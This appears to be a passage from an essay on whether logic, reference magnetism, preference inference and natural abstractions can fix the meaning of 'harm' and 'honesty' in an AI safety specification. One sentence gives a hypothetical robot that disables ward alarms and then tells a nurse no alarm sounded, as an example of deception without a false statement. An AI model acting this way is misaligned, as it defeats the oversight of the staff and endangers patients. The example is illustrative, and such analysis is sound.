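Both theorems assume full semantics, in which second-order variables range over every collection of objects in the domain. Leon Henkin introduced a more liberal alternative in 1950. A Henkin model is a structure together with a stock of collections, relations and functions on its domain, and the second-order variables range only over this stock. The stock must contain everything that a formula defines and satisfy certain axioms of choice. A full model is the special case in which the stock contains every collection, relation and function on the domain.

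The two semantics coincide for the hospital ward. The domain {a, b, 1, 2} has 16 subsets, and formulas such as "x = a or x = 1" define each one, so the stock must contain all 16. An infinite domain has more subsets than there are formulas to define them, so a stock can leave some out.

Under Henkin semantics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, second-order logic behaves much like first-order logic. A sentence follows from the axioms by the usual rules of proof exactly when it is true in every Henkin model of those axioms. Compactness and both Löwenheim–Skolem theorems hold again, and the earlier construction yields a Henkin model of PA² in which the pump shuts off only at a nonstandard step. The model's stock of sets does not contain the set of ordinary steps, so the induction axiom doesn't apply to that set.

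We cannot repair this by adding an axiom that the stock is complete. The obvious candidate, ∀X ∃Y ∀x (X(x) ↔ Y(x)), is true in every Henkin model, because X and Y both range only over the stock. It would express completeness only if X ranged over every collection. No other second-order sentence is true in exactly the full models either.

In *Models and Reality*, Putnam argued that using the second-order formalism does not fix its intended interpretation, and that his opponents must therefore "attribute to the mind special powers of 'grasping second-order notions'". This applies the just-more-theory reply to quantifiers. A realist who cites Dedekind's theorem to explain which structure arithmetic is about must first exclude Henkin models whose second-order quantifiers range over only some subsets of the domain. To do that, she needs the phrase "all subsets", which is as open to reinterpretation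 as "number".

The reply is stronger here than it was against causal theories. Devitt could answer that causation connects "cat" with cats whether or not anyone describes the connection. A realist can likewise insist that her variables range over all subsets, but she has no comparable account of what connects them to the subsets a Henkin model leaves out. Full semantics also presupposes a lot of set theory. The Encyclopedia gives a second-order sentence, containing only logical symbols, that has a full model if and only if the continuum hypothesis is true. Väänänen (2012), in *Second Order Logic or Set Theory?*, finds it very difficult to see any real difference between second-order logic and set theory as foundations for mathematics. Joel David Hamkins, who believes there are many universes of sets, takes Zermelo's theorem to show only that what counts as "all subsets" varies from one universe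 to another.

However, a sceptic who uses the Löwenheim–Skolem theorems to argue that we cannot single out the natural numbers has a problem too, because she relies on the notion of finiteness, which she disputes. Bays observes that first-order formulas can have any finite length but can't be infinite, so describing first-order logic at all requires that notion. This objection seems to merit an answer, but it supports much less than full semantics, because somebody might understand "finite" perfectly well and still have no definite idea of all the subsets of an infinite set.

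Adding "there are finitely many" to first-order logic as a new logical symbol is also enough to make arithmetic categorical. Stephen Read objects that this only moves the problem from the axioms to the meaning of the new symbol. Three other proposals are meant to avoid the problem.

### Internal categoricity

Charles Parsons stated categoricity as a sentence of second-order logic and proved it within that logic. Let the formula PA(N, 0, s) express that the objects with property N, the starting point 0 and the operation s satisfy the three axioms. Parsons's theorem is that if PA(N₁, 0₁, s₁) and PA(N₂, 0₂, s₂), then there is an isomorphism F between the two number systems. The theorem does not refer to models or truth. The proof can follow Dedekind's, because formulas define both F and the property "has exactly one partner in F", and the rules of second-order logic let us use anything a formula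 defines. We can check each step without choosing between full and Henkin semantics.

*Second order logic and Set Theory Redux* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that provability concerns only finite sequences of symbols and is no more problematic for second-order sentences than for first-order ones. Internal categoricity also implies Dedekind's result, because whatever is provable is true in every Henkin model, and full models are Henkin models.

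However, F connects number systems only within one Henkin model. *Tracing Internal Categoricity* (2020) notes that nothing follows about systems in different Henkin models, and that some of these systems are nonstandard. Suppose two engineers each describe the steps of the pump's operation, and one Henkin model contains both timelines. The timelines must match, but both may contain nonstandard steps. Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity cannot explain how mathematical language gets its interpretation, or refute a sceptic who doubts that this interpretation is unique.

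They see a more modest use for it, based on Parsons's story about Kurt and Michael, who both do arithmetic but have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". If each learns the other's words and accepts the other's axioms, either of them can prove that the two number systems are isomorphic. When they disagree about a sentence of arithmetic, they can then be sure that only one of them is right. This is a good answer to the worry that everyone might have private numbers, but it doesn't address the sceptic's worry that Kurt and Michael might share nonstandard ones.

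### Open-ended schemas

Kurt and Michael have to apply induction to each other's predicates. Vann McGee, Parsons and Shaughan Lavine build this requirement into arithmetic. First-order induction is a schema, a template that yields one axiom for every formula of a given language. These philosophers treat the schema as open-ended, so that it also covers any predicate later added to the language. If anyone introduces a predicate that is true of only the ordinary steps, and of all of them, induction excludes the nonstandard steps.

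Internal categoricity also has first-order versions. A first-order language cannot directly state that an isomorphism exists, but *Philosophical Uses of Categoricity Arguments* (2022) reports that a version for arithmetic is provable with some extra machinery. For set theory, *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* (2025) discusses Väänänen's method, which puts two membership symbols into one language and links them through a combined theory.

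McGee also improves on Zermelo's result. He starts from second-order ZFC with objects that are not sets, and adds an axiom that these objects form a set. He proves that if the variables of two such theories range over absolutely everything, their pure sets (those built up without any non-sets) are isomorphic. Roughly, neither hierarchy of sets can be taller than the other because neither leaves anything out. He concludes that every sentence of pure set theory has a determinate truth value. Button and Walsh reply that the theorem is internal and is not about sentences, so it shows only that two set theorists who disagree cannot both be right.

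Hartry Field asks what entitles Kurt to assume that Michael will accept induction for predicates Kurt introduces. In McGee's case, Kurt must also assume that Michael's "everything" has no hidden restriction. These assumptions seem reasonable between colleagues, but a sceptic won't grant them. She can add that a commitment to all future predicates helps only if one of them applies to exactly the ordinary steps. If the engineers introduce the word "ordinary" for this purpose, then on her reading it applies to every step of the rogue pump, so induction for "ordinary" is true and excludes nothing.

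### Tennenbaum's theorem

Stanley Tennenbaum proved in 1959 that all computable models of first-order arithmetic are isomorphic. A model is computable if we can label its objects with ordinary numbers so that programs can calculate its addition and multiplication from the labels. The standard model is computable, so no nonstandard model is.

The proof relies on the fact that a nonstandard number can encode information that no program could work out. Some programs halt with the answer "yes", some halt with "no", and others never halt. No program that always halts can separate the first group from the second. But any nonstandard model contains a number c that is divisible by the nth prime if the nth program answers "yes", and not divisible by it if the nth program answers "no". An ordinary number has only finitely many prime factors, whereas c can have infinitely many. If the model's addition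 were computable, a program could find out whether 7 divides c by searching for a number in the model that, when seven copies of it are added together, gives either c or a number at most 6 below c. It could do the same for every other ordinary prime, and so separate the two groups of programs, which is impossible.

People's ability to add does not show that their numbers are the standard ones. A computation has to end after finitely many steps, so if "finitely many" has an unintended reading, "computable" does too. Button and Walsh therefore ask for a notion of computability that does not depend on arithmetic. A pocket calculator does not provide one, even though it works however we interpret our words. All the calculators ever built will add only finitely many pairs of numbers, and those sums are the same in every nonstandard model as in the standard one.

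### Yudkowsky's posts on numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, took up these questions in a series of blog posts in 2012 and 2013. In the dialogue *Logical Pinpointing*, a logician who claims never to have heard of numbers keeps proposing structures that fit the axioms given so far, such as a loop in which the successor of 1 is 0. The other speaker excludes each structure with another axiom, and needs second-order induction to exclude a separate chain that is endless in both directions. Yudkowsky concludes that the axioms pick out the numbers up to isomorphism, and that this is how we can talk about numbers without any causal contact with them. *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* applies the point to programs that in fact run forever but, like the pump, shut off at a nonstandard time in some model of first-order arithmetic.

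The economist Steven Landsburg replied in *Accounting for Numbers* (2012) that second-order arithmetic does have a unique model, but that this does not explain how we come to talk about numbers. He argues that one must already understand what second-order axioms mean to work out everything that follows from them, so inference cannot be the source of their meaning. He writes that "meaning comes first", and that Yudkowsky has only reduced the problem of numbers to the problem of sets. *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* raises the same worry about circularity, because the argument justifies belief in a unique model of arithmetic by appeal to the uniqueness of a much more complex structure.

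In *Second-Order Logic*, Yudkowsky has one speaker raise a similar objection. Second-order logic has the same theorems as a first-order theory with two sorts of objects, individuals and collections, so its extra power depends on trusting that "all properties" really means all of them. The other speaker answers with physics. He expects to experience only standard times, and he does not expect a machine searching for a contradiction in first-order arithmetic ever to find one, although in some models of arithmetic it does so at a nonstandard time. This is a sensible expectation, but watching the machine could never confirm that time is standard, because a machine that has found nothing so far would look the same if time were nonstandard.

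This speaker suggests that an AI system act as if only the smallest possible system of numbers ever appears in physics. The AI could then learn induction as one short hypothesis instead of an infinite list of axioms. He says he doesn't know how to formalize the proposal, and his opponent suspects that the result would look just like reasoning in first-order set theory.

### The cost for proofs

No proof system with machine-checkable proofs proves every consequence of PA² under full semantics and nothing else. By Dedekind's theorem, these consequences include every true sentence of arithmetic. If such a system existed, a computer could decide whether any arithmetical sentence is true by listing proofs until it found one of the sentence or of its negation. Results by Gödel and Tarski show that no computer can do this.

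Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in PA² and shuts off the pump if it finds one. PA² is true of the natural numbers, so the program never finds a contradiction and the pump runs forever in every full model. But the engineers cannot prove this from PA² and a description of the program. Such a proof would let PA² prove that PA² is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The pump therefore shuts off in some Henkin model, at a nonstandard step. Full semantics does not help software that checks second-order proofs here, because any result the software can verify also holds in all Henkin models.

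For claims that can be stated in some simpler languages, the engineers can have both ordinary time and a complete method of verification. In the early 1960s, Julius Richard Büchi and Calvin Elgot showed that a mechanical procedure can decide every sentence about the natural numbers in one such language. The language has successor but not addition or multiplication, and its second-order variables stand for properties but not for relations. The procedure translates each sentence into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence of symbols. The language can state, for example, that the pump shuts off at some step and stays off afterwards.

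### Why categoricity does not secure "harm"

Second-order logic can define several notions that a safety specification may need, such as reachability. An object b is reachable from an object a if b belongs to every collection that contains a and everything one step away from any member of the collection. Under full semantics, this definition excludes the infinite network in which the root terminates while the other nodes are still running.

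"Harm" is different, because categoricity fixes a structure only up to isomorphism. Exchanging actions 1 and 2 throughout the interpretation turns the collection {1, a} into {2, a} and vice versa, but the domain still has the same 16 subsets. Second-order quantifiers therefore range over the same collections, and every sentence keeps its truth value. Button and Walsh note that we can make "27" refer to anything we like by the same method. This rarely matters in arithmetic, since mathematicians usually care only about the pattern that the numbers form. It matters for "harm" because the pattern alone does not determine whether an action injures a patient.

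A categorical theory can still be false of the ward. A complete first-order description that lists (1, a) as the only case of harm is categorical, but it is false if action 2 is slowly damaging patient b.

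## Reference magnetism

Causal theorists hold that causal links between speakers and things determine the intended interpretation. Lewis argued instead that some properties are better candidates for reference than others, whatever anyone says or thinks about them. Philosophers call this view reference magnetism because the better candidates seem to attract words.

Lewis took the idea from G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists in 1980 but said he was not a realist himself. Lewis had seen a draft two years earlier. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019), in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*, quote the letter in which Lewis praised Merrill's requirement that predicates stand for genuine relations.

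### Silver, metal, green and grue

As Bianchi pointed out, permuted readings depend on letting a predicate stand for any class of objects, however little its members have in common. Lewis holds that only a minority of classes have boundaries that follow objective similarities and differences between things. Merrill had held that a class either qualifies as a referent or doesn't, but Lewis made it a matter of degree. The silver things are a more natural class than the metal things, the metal things more natural than the green things, the green things more natural than the "grue" things (those that are green before a certain date and blue after it), and the grue things far more natural than a random handful of objects.

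Naturalness cannot be the only thing that determines reference, since the word "grue" refers to grue things. On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation best balances making people's total theory true with giving their words natural referents. He leaves the relative weight of these aims vague, and accepts that the reference of many words will be slightly indeterminate as a result.

Lewis took the most natural properties to be those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. On his view, other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to the physical ones. The chain for "cat" is long, but far shorter than the chain for a random class would be. This is his answer to the objection that people had words for cats and stars long before they had any for the properties of quarks.

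*Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) turns this into a measure. It uses a language whose predicates stand only for perfectly natural properties, together with the usual logical symbols. A property's degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition in that language, counted, say, in connectives such as "and" and "not". If positive charge and a mass of 1 kg are both perfectly natural, having both has degree 1. Lower degrees are better, and adding up the degrees for all the words gives a score for the whole interpretation.

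This measure counts against permuted readings. When we swap the ward's two actions, "Harms" holds of x and y if the action that x trades places with harms y. This definition is longer than the definition of harm because it includes that definition and adds the swap. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, points out that permuted readings are not guaranteed to be longer, because somebody might find a shorter description of the permuted relation. A perfectly symmetrical universe could also produce a tie. He doubts that such special cases would damage Lewis's view much.

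### How an ideal theory can be false

Putnam's ideal-theory argument lets each predicate apply to whatever makes the theory true. If Lewis is right, many of the resulting readings are unintended even though they fit every observation, because their predicates stand for gerrymandered classes. The theory may be false on every reading that remains.

Suppose action 2 damages patient b in a way no possible test could reveal. S is true if "Harms" covers only the pair (1, a). But what happens inside b is of the same kind as what happens inside a, so a relation that includes only one of the two cases needs an extra clause in its definition. If that clause counts against the interpretation more than the truth of S counts for it, "Harms" also covers (2, b) and S is false. Van Fraassen's theory that infinitely many things are water is false for the same reason, because an interpretation that makes it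 true has to include things that have nothing in common with water.

Putnam could call this just more theory. Lewis answers, as he does for any constraint, that the referents must actually be natural. Putnam also called the privileged classes "spooky" and "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that physicists claim to discover which properties are special, so someone who treats all classes as equal cannot take physics at face value.

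None of this would force Putnam to concede that the gerrymandered readings are unintended, and in 1989 Barry Taylor convinced Lewis that nothing he could say would do so. According to Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, Lewis then settled for a draw, which he thought left him free to keep believing that "cat" does not refer to cherries.

### What makes a property natural

Lewis never defined naturalness. He left open whether to explain it by objective resemblance, by universals (properties that exist in their own right and that many objects share), or not at all. One can reasonably object that his account explains reference using a notion that is itself unexplained.

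Williams partly defends the appeal to naturalness by pointing out that Lewis also needed it for his account of laws of nature, not only to answer Putnam. Lewis held that the laws are the general statements in whichever theory of the world best combines simplicity with information. But anyone can make a physical theory T look simple by inventing a predicate F that means "is such that T is true" and replacing all of T with ∃x F(x). To prevent this, Lewis compared theories only after translating them into the language of perfectly natural properties. If the correct account of what words mean is also the simplest one that fits how people use them, the same rule makes it favour natural referents. This defence doesn't explain what naturalness is, though, and it gives someone who rejects Lewis's account of laws no reason to accept his account of reference.

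Mary Kate McGowan argued in 2001 that people's attitudes alone give some properties a special status. Lewis wrote back that people can privilege a property only if their thoughts are about that property rather than a gerrymandered rival, and he thought this already requires some properties to be special independently of us. Here Lewis assumed that nothing else could make thoughts determinate, which a causal theorist such as Devitt would deny.

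### Words that refer to numbers

Permuted readings score badly because each is the intended reading plus a complication. Williams constructs a rival reading that does not start from the intended one. He argues against the version of Lewis's view in which the total theory consists of platitudes that everyone accepts.

1. Suppose the platitudes are consistent with there being only finitely many things, say n of them.
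2. By a construction of Henkin's, they then have a model whose objects are the numbers from 0 to n − 1. For example, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog" are both true if the only objects are 0 and 1 and "dog" applies to 0.
3. Each predicate applies to finitely many numbers, so we can define it by listing them. The whole list takes some fixed number of connectives, m.
4. The intended reading needs definitions of "human", "table" and so on in terms of fundamental physics.
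5. Imagine a world like ours from the quarks up, but in which smaller particles make up the quarks, still smaller ones make up those, and so on for many layers. Each layer lengthens the definitions in step 4, while m stays the same.
6. With enough layers, the definitions take more than m connectives. Both readings make all the platitudes true, so the one about numbers scores better.

In such a world, which Williams calls Pythagorean, people talk and behave exactly as we do, but their word "dog" refers to numbers. This is hard to believe, but we can't easily rule out that we live in such a world, because m and the length of the physical definitions are both enormous and nobody knows which is larger.

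Lewis's defenders can reply in several ways. *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (Drobňák 2022) disputes the assumption that the reading about numbers is independent of the world's fundamental properties. Williams himself notes that one could drop the platitudes and start from the conventions that govern when people utter a sentence, although he is not sure this avoids the problem. Lewis's defenders could also deny that perfectly natural properties occur only in microphysics. If being a dog is natural at the level of biology, extra layers beneath the quarks make no difference. This seems the most plausible repair, since it would be strange for the meaning of "dog" to depend on how many layers there are beneath the quarks.

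### Whether Lewis believed it

Wolfgang Schwarz argued in 2014 that Lewis never held the view he defended against Putnam. Elsewhere Lewis explained meaning by conventions, roughly that people utter a sentence only if they have a certain belief. Those conventions have no role if magnetism and a total theory together fix meaning. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz adds that the view works only if the logical words already have fixed meanings. Lewis mentions this requirement, but only as a difficulty for Putnam. Lewis also wrote that it would be better to start with the content of beliefs and desires before turning to language.

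Janssen-Lauret and MacBride reply by citing Lewis's correspondence. In 1988 he told a colleague, "My view is inegalitarian-descriptivist", and in 2001, the year he died, he still wrote that determinate content requires reference magnetism. They see no conflict between this view and the conventions, which settle the truth conditions of whole sentences but leave open what the individual words refer to.

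Schwarz replies that the letters fit his interpretation. He agrees that Lewis thought naturalness affects what words mean by limiting what beliefs and desires can be about, but he denies that it affects their meaning directly. He also points out a footnote that his critics had missed and that he considers the best evidence against him. In it Lewis describes some things as by their nature more eligible than others to be referents.

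The letters make it hard to maintain that Lewis was merely humouring Putnam. It is still disputed whether naturalness affects reference only through beliefs and desires, and this matters for specifications. If it does, naturalness helps fix what the engineers' symbol "Harms" refers to because the engineers have thoughts about harm. It would not help in the same way with an internal variable that emerged from training and that nobody had in mind.

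### Harm, honesty and their simpler neighbours

Magnetism works best for scientific words. In Field's example, Newton's word "mass" could refer to rest mass or to relativistic mass, which grows with speed. Physicists now find rest mass more interesting, and Williams observes that we tend to interpret Newton as having talked about it all along. A preference for natural properties explains this tendency.

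The same preference is undesirable for "harm". Few would expect harm to be one of the properties of physics, and some similar properties have shorter definitions. One is tissue damage, which differs from harm when a surgeon makes a useful incision, or when a sedative badly frightens a patient without injuring tissue. Another is reported distress, which misses harm to unconscious patients and includes complaints about the taste of medicine.

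Suppose the staff accept a few hundred sentences about which past actions harmed whom. The table illustrates the balance with invented numbers. Each reading's score is the length of its definition plus a penalty for each accepted sentence it makes false, and the lowest score is best.

| Reading of "Harms" | Connectives | False sentences | Score at 100 per false sentence | Score at 500 per false sentence |
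|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| tissue damage | 2,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| reported distress | 3,000 | 30 | 6,000 | 18,000 |

"Harms" means tissue damage at the lower penalty and harm at the higher one. The two interpretations tie at a penalty of 300. Since Lewis leaves the trade-off between naturalness and fit vague, the engineers can't tell from his theory which of these they have specified.

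The staff can still improve their chances. If they recorded 100 verdicts that the tissue-damage reading gets wrong instead of 10, that reading would score 12,000 even at the lower penalty. In Putnam's argument, by contrast, extra sentences could not exclude a reading, since some reinterpretation made all of them true without any penalty. So if magnetism is right, it is worth collecting cases that distinguish harm from similar concepts.

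Honesty has a similar neighbour, literal truth. A robot that disables the alarms and then tells a nurse that no alarm has sounded all night is being dishonest, even though its statement is true. If a robot reports a wrong figure because its scale is worn, it has said something false without being dishonest. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes and wants the listener to believe, so its definition is probably longer than that of literal truth.

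### Naturalness relative to a science or a language

One might object that the naturalness of harm should not be measured by its distance from microphysics. Williams is sympathetic, since he has no idea how to define shoes or string in microphysical terms. He considers three ways to change the standard.

The most conservative option is to allow perfectly natural properties in sciences such as geology and biology, wherever there are laws, causes and objective similarities. This removes the dependence on quarks. It probably helps more with tissue damage than with harm, because pathology has laws about tissue damage, whereas what counts as harm also depends on what is good for a person. Williams notes that even this larger stock of properties may not be enough to define words that both describe and evaluate, and "honest" is such a word. We could add psychology to the list, but if beliefs and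 perhaps reference itself count as natural, the theory no longer explains reference in other terms.

Another option is to give up on definitions and treat "more natural than" as basic. We judge green more natural than grue without defining either. But an interpretation assigns referents to many words, and comparing them word by word may not produce a winner. Williams gives an example with three interpretations, A, B and C, of the words "rock", "tree" and "human":

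| Word | Most natural referent | Second | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | A | B | C |
| tree | B | C | A |
| human | C | A | B |

A is better than B for two of the three words, B is better than C for two, and C is better than A for two. To choose between them, we would need to know how much more natural one referent is than another, which the lengths of definitions had provided.

The last option is to measure the length of definitions in a human language such as English. Harm can then be defined in one word, so tissue damage loses its advantage. Williams raises several objections. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green", the account wrongly draws the reference of "vert" towards green. It also makes the meaning of French words depend on English vocabulary, and it explains reference using words that must already refer.

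The last objection is serious for a philosopher who wants to answer Putnam, but it matters less for the engineers, because they already understand "harm" and want to talk about the category people care about. But the standard then comes from people, and the engineers cannot expect a machine to arrive at it just by looking for the sharpest boundaries in nature. Whether machines and people still tend to learn the same concepts is an empirical question.

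### Simplicity and human preferences

A computer can apply a rule much like Lewis's by preferring the hypothesis with the shortest program. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) tests whether this rule is enough to infer what a person wants from what they do. This matters for safety because a system that can infer what people want to avoid might not need anyone to define harm.

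They assume that the observer knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split π into a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function represents what the person wants by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's rationality and errors. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π.

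Without further assumptions, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. They show that three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

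- The planner always outputs π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

The proof starts from the simplest compatible pair. Running its planner on its reward function gives π, and a few more lines of code produce any of the degenerate pairs from π. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

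Another rival pairs −R with −p, the planner that treats every reward function as its negative. This pair gives the same policy as p applied to R, so a person who pursues certain goals fairly well behaves exactly like one who has the opposite goals and acts against them.

Suppose a nurse on the ward nearly always chooses action 2 but sometimes, late in the night shift, chooses the harmful action 1 for patient a. All five explanations in the table predict the same behaviour.

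| How the nurse plans | What the nurse wants | The late-night overdose |
|---|---|---|
| sensibly, but carelessly when tired | unharmed patients | a mistake |
| by a routine that ignores all wants | nothing | part of the routine |
| by always taking the most rewarding action | to do whatever the nurse does | just what the nurse wanted |
| by always taking the least rewarding action | to avoid whatever the nurse does | a failure, like everything else |
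| as in the first row, but with every want reversed | harmed patients | a rare success |

Watching the nurse for longer doesn't help, because the observer already knows the nurse's whole policy. The problem resembles Putnam's in this respect. But permuted readings of S all give it the same truth value, whereas a robot trying to give the nurse what the nurse wants would act very differently depending on whether it followed the first row or the last.

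The paper also conjectures that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic planner has to contain exact facts about human error, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle what counts as an error, which people judge differently between cultures and sometimes from one day to the next. These are good reasons to expect a long program, although nobody can calculate its length.

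Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and all other pairs have very long names. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, have short programs. Lewis would say that one language is privileged by nature. This doesn't seem to help, because a language built on physical properties would still need those operations, and a minus sign would be as short in it as in any other. To design a language that favours the sensible pair, one would already have to know which pair that is.

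Other measures of simplicity do no better. If running time counts as well as length, the first degenerate pair still does just as well, and the other two can too if planners may read the code of the reward function. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward alone does not help, since one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but it should still allow mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another in the rest.

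Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people did not learn these from observation alone. They suggest building a minimal set of these assumptions into machines. This resembles measuring naturalness in a human language, since in both cases people supply the standard because simplicity and physics don't provide one.

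Looking inside the agent might also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win and expect to lose because he looks confident. If Alice were a program, her code could show which, since she would calculate the odds using a function called "card estimate" in the first case and "player estimate" in the second. But that works only if the names mean what they appear to mean, and human brains have no such labels.

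## The natural abstraction hypothesis

A machine cannot work out what people want from a preference for simplicity, but it may still acquire many of their concepts by learning about the same world. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectures that this happens quite generally, and calls the conjecture the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of his work, summarizes it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

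Reference magnetism and the natural abstraction hypothesis both favour some concepts over others, but Lewis wanted to explain what makes a word refer to one property rather than another, while Wentworth predicts which concepts learners will represent. Experiments could show that Wentworth is right about trees and wrong about harm. His hypothesis could be true even if reference magnetism is false. Even if every trained network had an internal variable for harm, that alone would not connect the robot's symbol "Harms" to that variable.

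Making the connection should be easier if the hypothesis is true. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Those examples fit a vast number of classes, so babies must have narrowed down the candidates before they hear the word.

### Natural latents

To make the hypothesis precise, one has to say which concepts different learners should share. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain its observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, such as the air at two ends of a room. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent Λ natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

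- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions when the air has settled. We can estimate it equally well at either end of the room. Once we know it, learning the exact motions of the molecules at one end doesn't help us predict those at the other. Unlike Lewis's measure of naturalness, these conditions depend only on how the parts vary together, so extra layers of particles beneath the quarks would make no difference.

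With two parts, redundancy means that we can recover the latent when either part is missing. With more parts, recovering the latent from each part alone is a stricter requirement than recovering it when any one part is missing. For example, no single roll of a die reveals its bias, but any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other.

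They work through a similar case with a coin. Its bias, the probability of heads, can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Carol tosses the coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and these two runs are X₁ and X₂. If she doesn't know the bias, each run gives her information about the other. For example, if the first has 700 heads, the second will very probably have between 660 and 740. If she knows that the bias is 0.7, she learns nothing new about the second run from the first. The bias therefore satisfies mediation exactly, but it satisfies redundancy only roughly, because a run with 700 heads is also compatible with a bias of 0.69 or 0.71.

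The median of a run records only whether most tosses were heads or tails. Both runs nearly always have the same median unless the bias is close to ½, so the median nearly satisfies redundancy. It fails mediation, because even if Carol knows that heads are in the majority, seeing 700 heads in the first run would still lead her to expect about 700 in the second. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth would be a compromise. Coarser rounding makes the value easier to recover from one run, but leaves more of the connection between the runs unexplained.

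Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall from redundancy in bits of entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair toss has 1 bit of entropy and a certain outcome has 0. After seeing the second run, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. Nearly all of this comes from biases within about 0.03 of ½, where the median is almost a fair toss. These biases make up 6% of the range, so the average is close to 0.06.

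Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The information that both parts carry has to pass through the mediating latent, so that latent must contain it. If the conditions hold only approximately, the remaining uncertainty is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For the coin this comes to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so the bias nearly determines the median. Both figures are for the median, and Wentworth and Lorell do not calculate how close the bias comes to being natural.

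### Translating between two learners

Their main theorem is about two learners, Alice and Bob, who have their own models of the same system, with latents Λᴬ and Λᴮ. It assumes that:

1. Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂.
2. They assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
3. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Alice's latent, and also given Bob's.

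Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's latent is natural, so that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal it. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Since these two quantities are also always equal, neither can vary, so each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could also use X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

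If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents differ only in how they label their values. The theorem also allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy.

To apply this to the ward, let X₁ be a patient's oximeter readings in the half hour after a dose and X₂ the readings in the next half hour. Suppose the depth of sedation explains everything the two sets of readings have in common, and that we can recover it from either set. Then any learner that meets the theorem's assumptions must represent the depth of sedation in some form.

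No similar conclusion follows for harm. Two patients can be equally drowsy when one wanted to sleep and the other misses his daughter's only visit. Their readings are the same, so no function of the readings can identify which patient the dose harmed. Harm is therefore not a natural latent over these two parts. It might be one over another pair, such as what patients say and what their families say, but someone would have to find that pair and check both conditions. Some systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell concede that learners who want to communicate still have to work out which words stand for natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

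The assumption that both learners make the same predictions is a strong one for an AI system that is supposed to know more than people do. If the robot foresees slow damage to patient b that no nurse would predict, the robot and the nurses predict different results for future blood tests. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that learners can in principle settle such differences by experiment, but the engineers have to choose their concepts before anyone has done all the experiments.

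The theorem doesn't answer Putnam's argument either, because it assumes that Alice and Bob are talking about the same observations. This is harmless if both are connected to the same oximeter, but it is the kind of assumption Putnam questions.

### Evidence from neural networks

If learners converge on the same concepts, separately trained networks should arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, collected early evidence that they do. A network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. For each input, Huh and colleagues found the nearest neighbours in each of two networks and calculated what fraction the two sets had in common.

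They did this for 78 vision models, and those that performed better on a range of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, in part because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. They also noted that touch can convey shape but not colour, so learners with different sensors may never converge completely.

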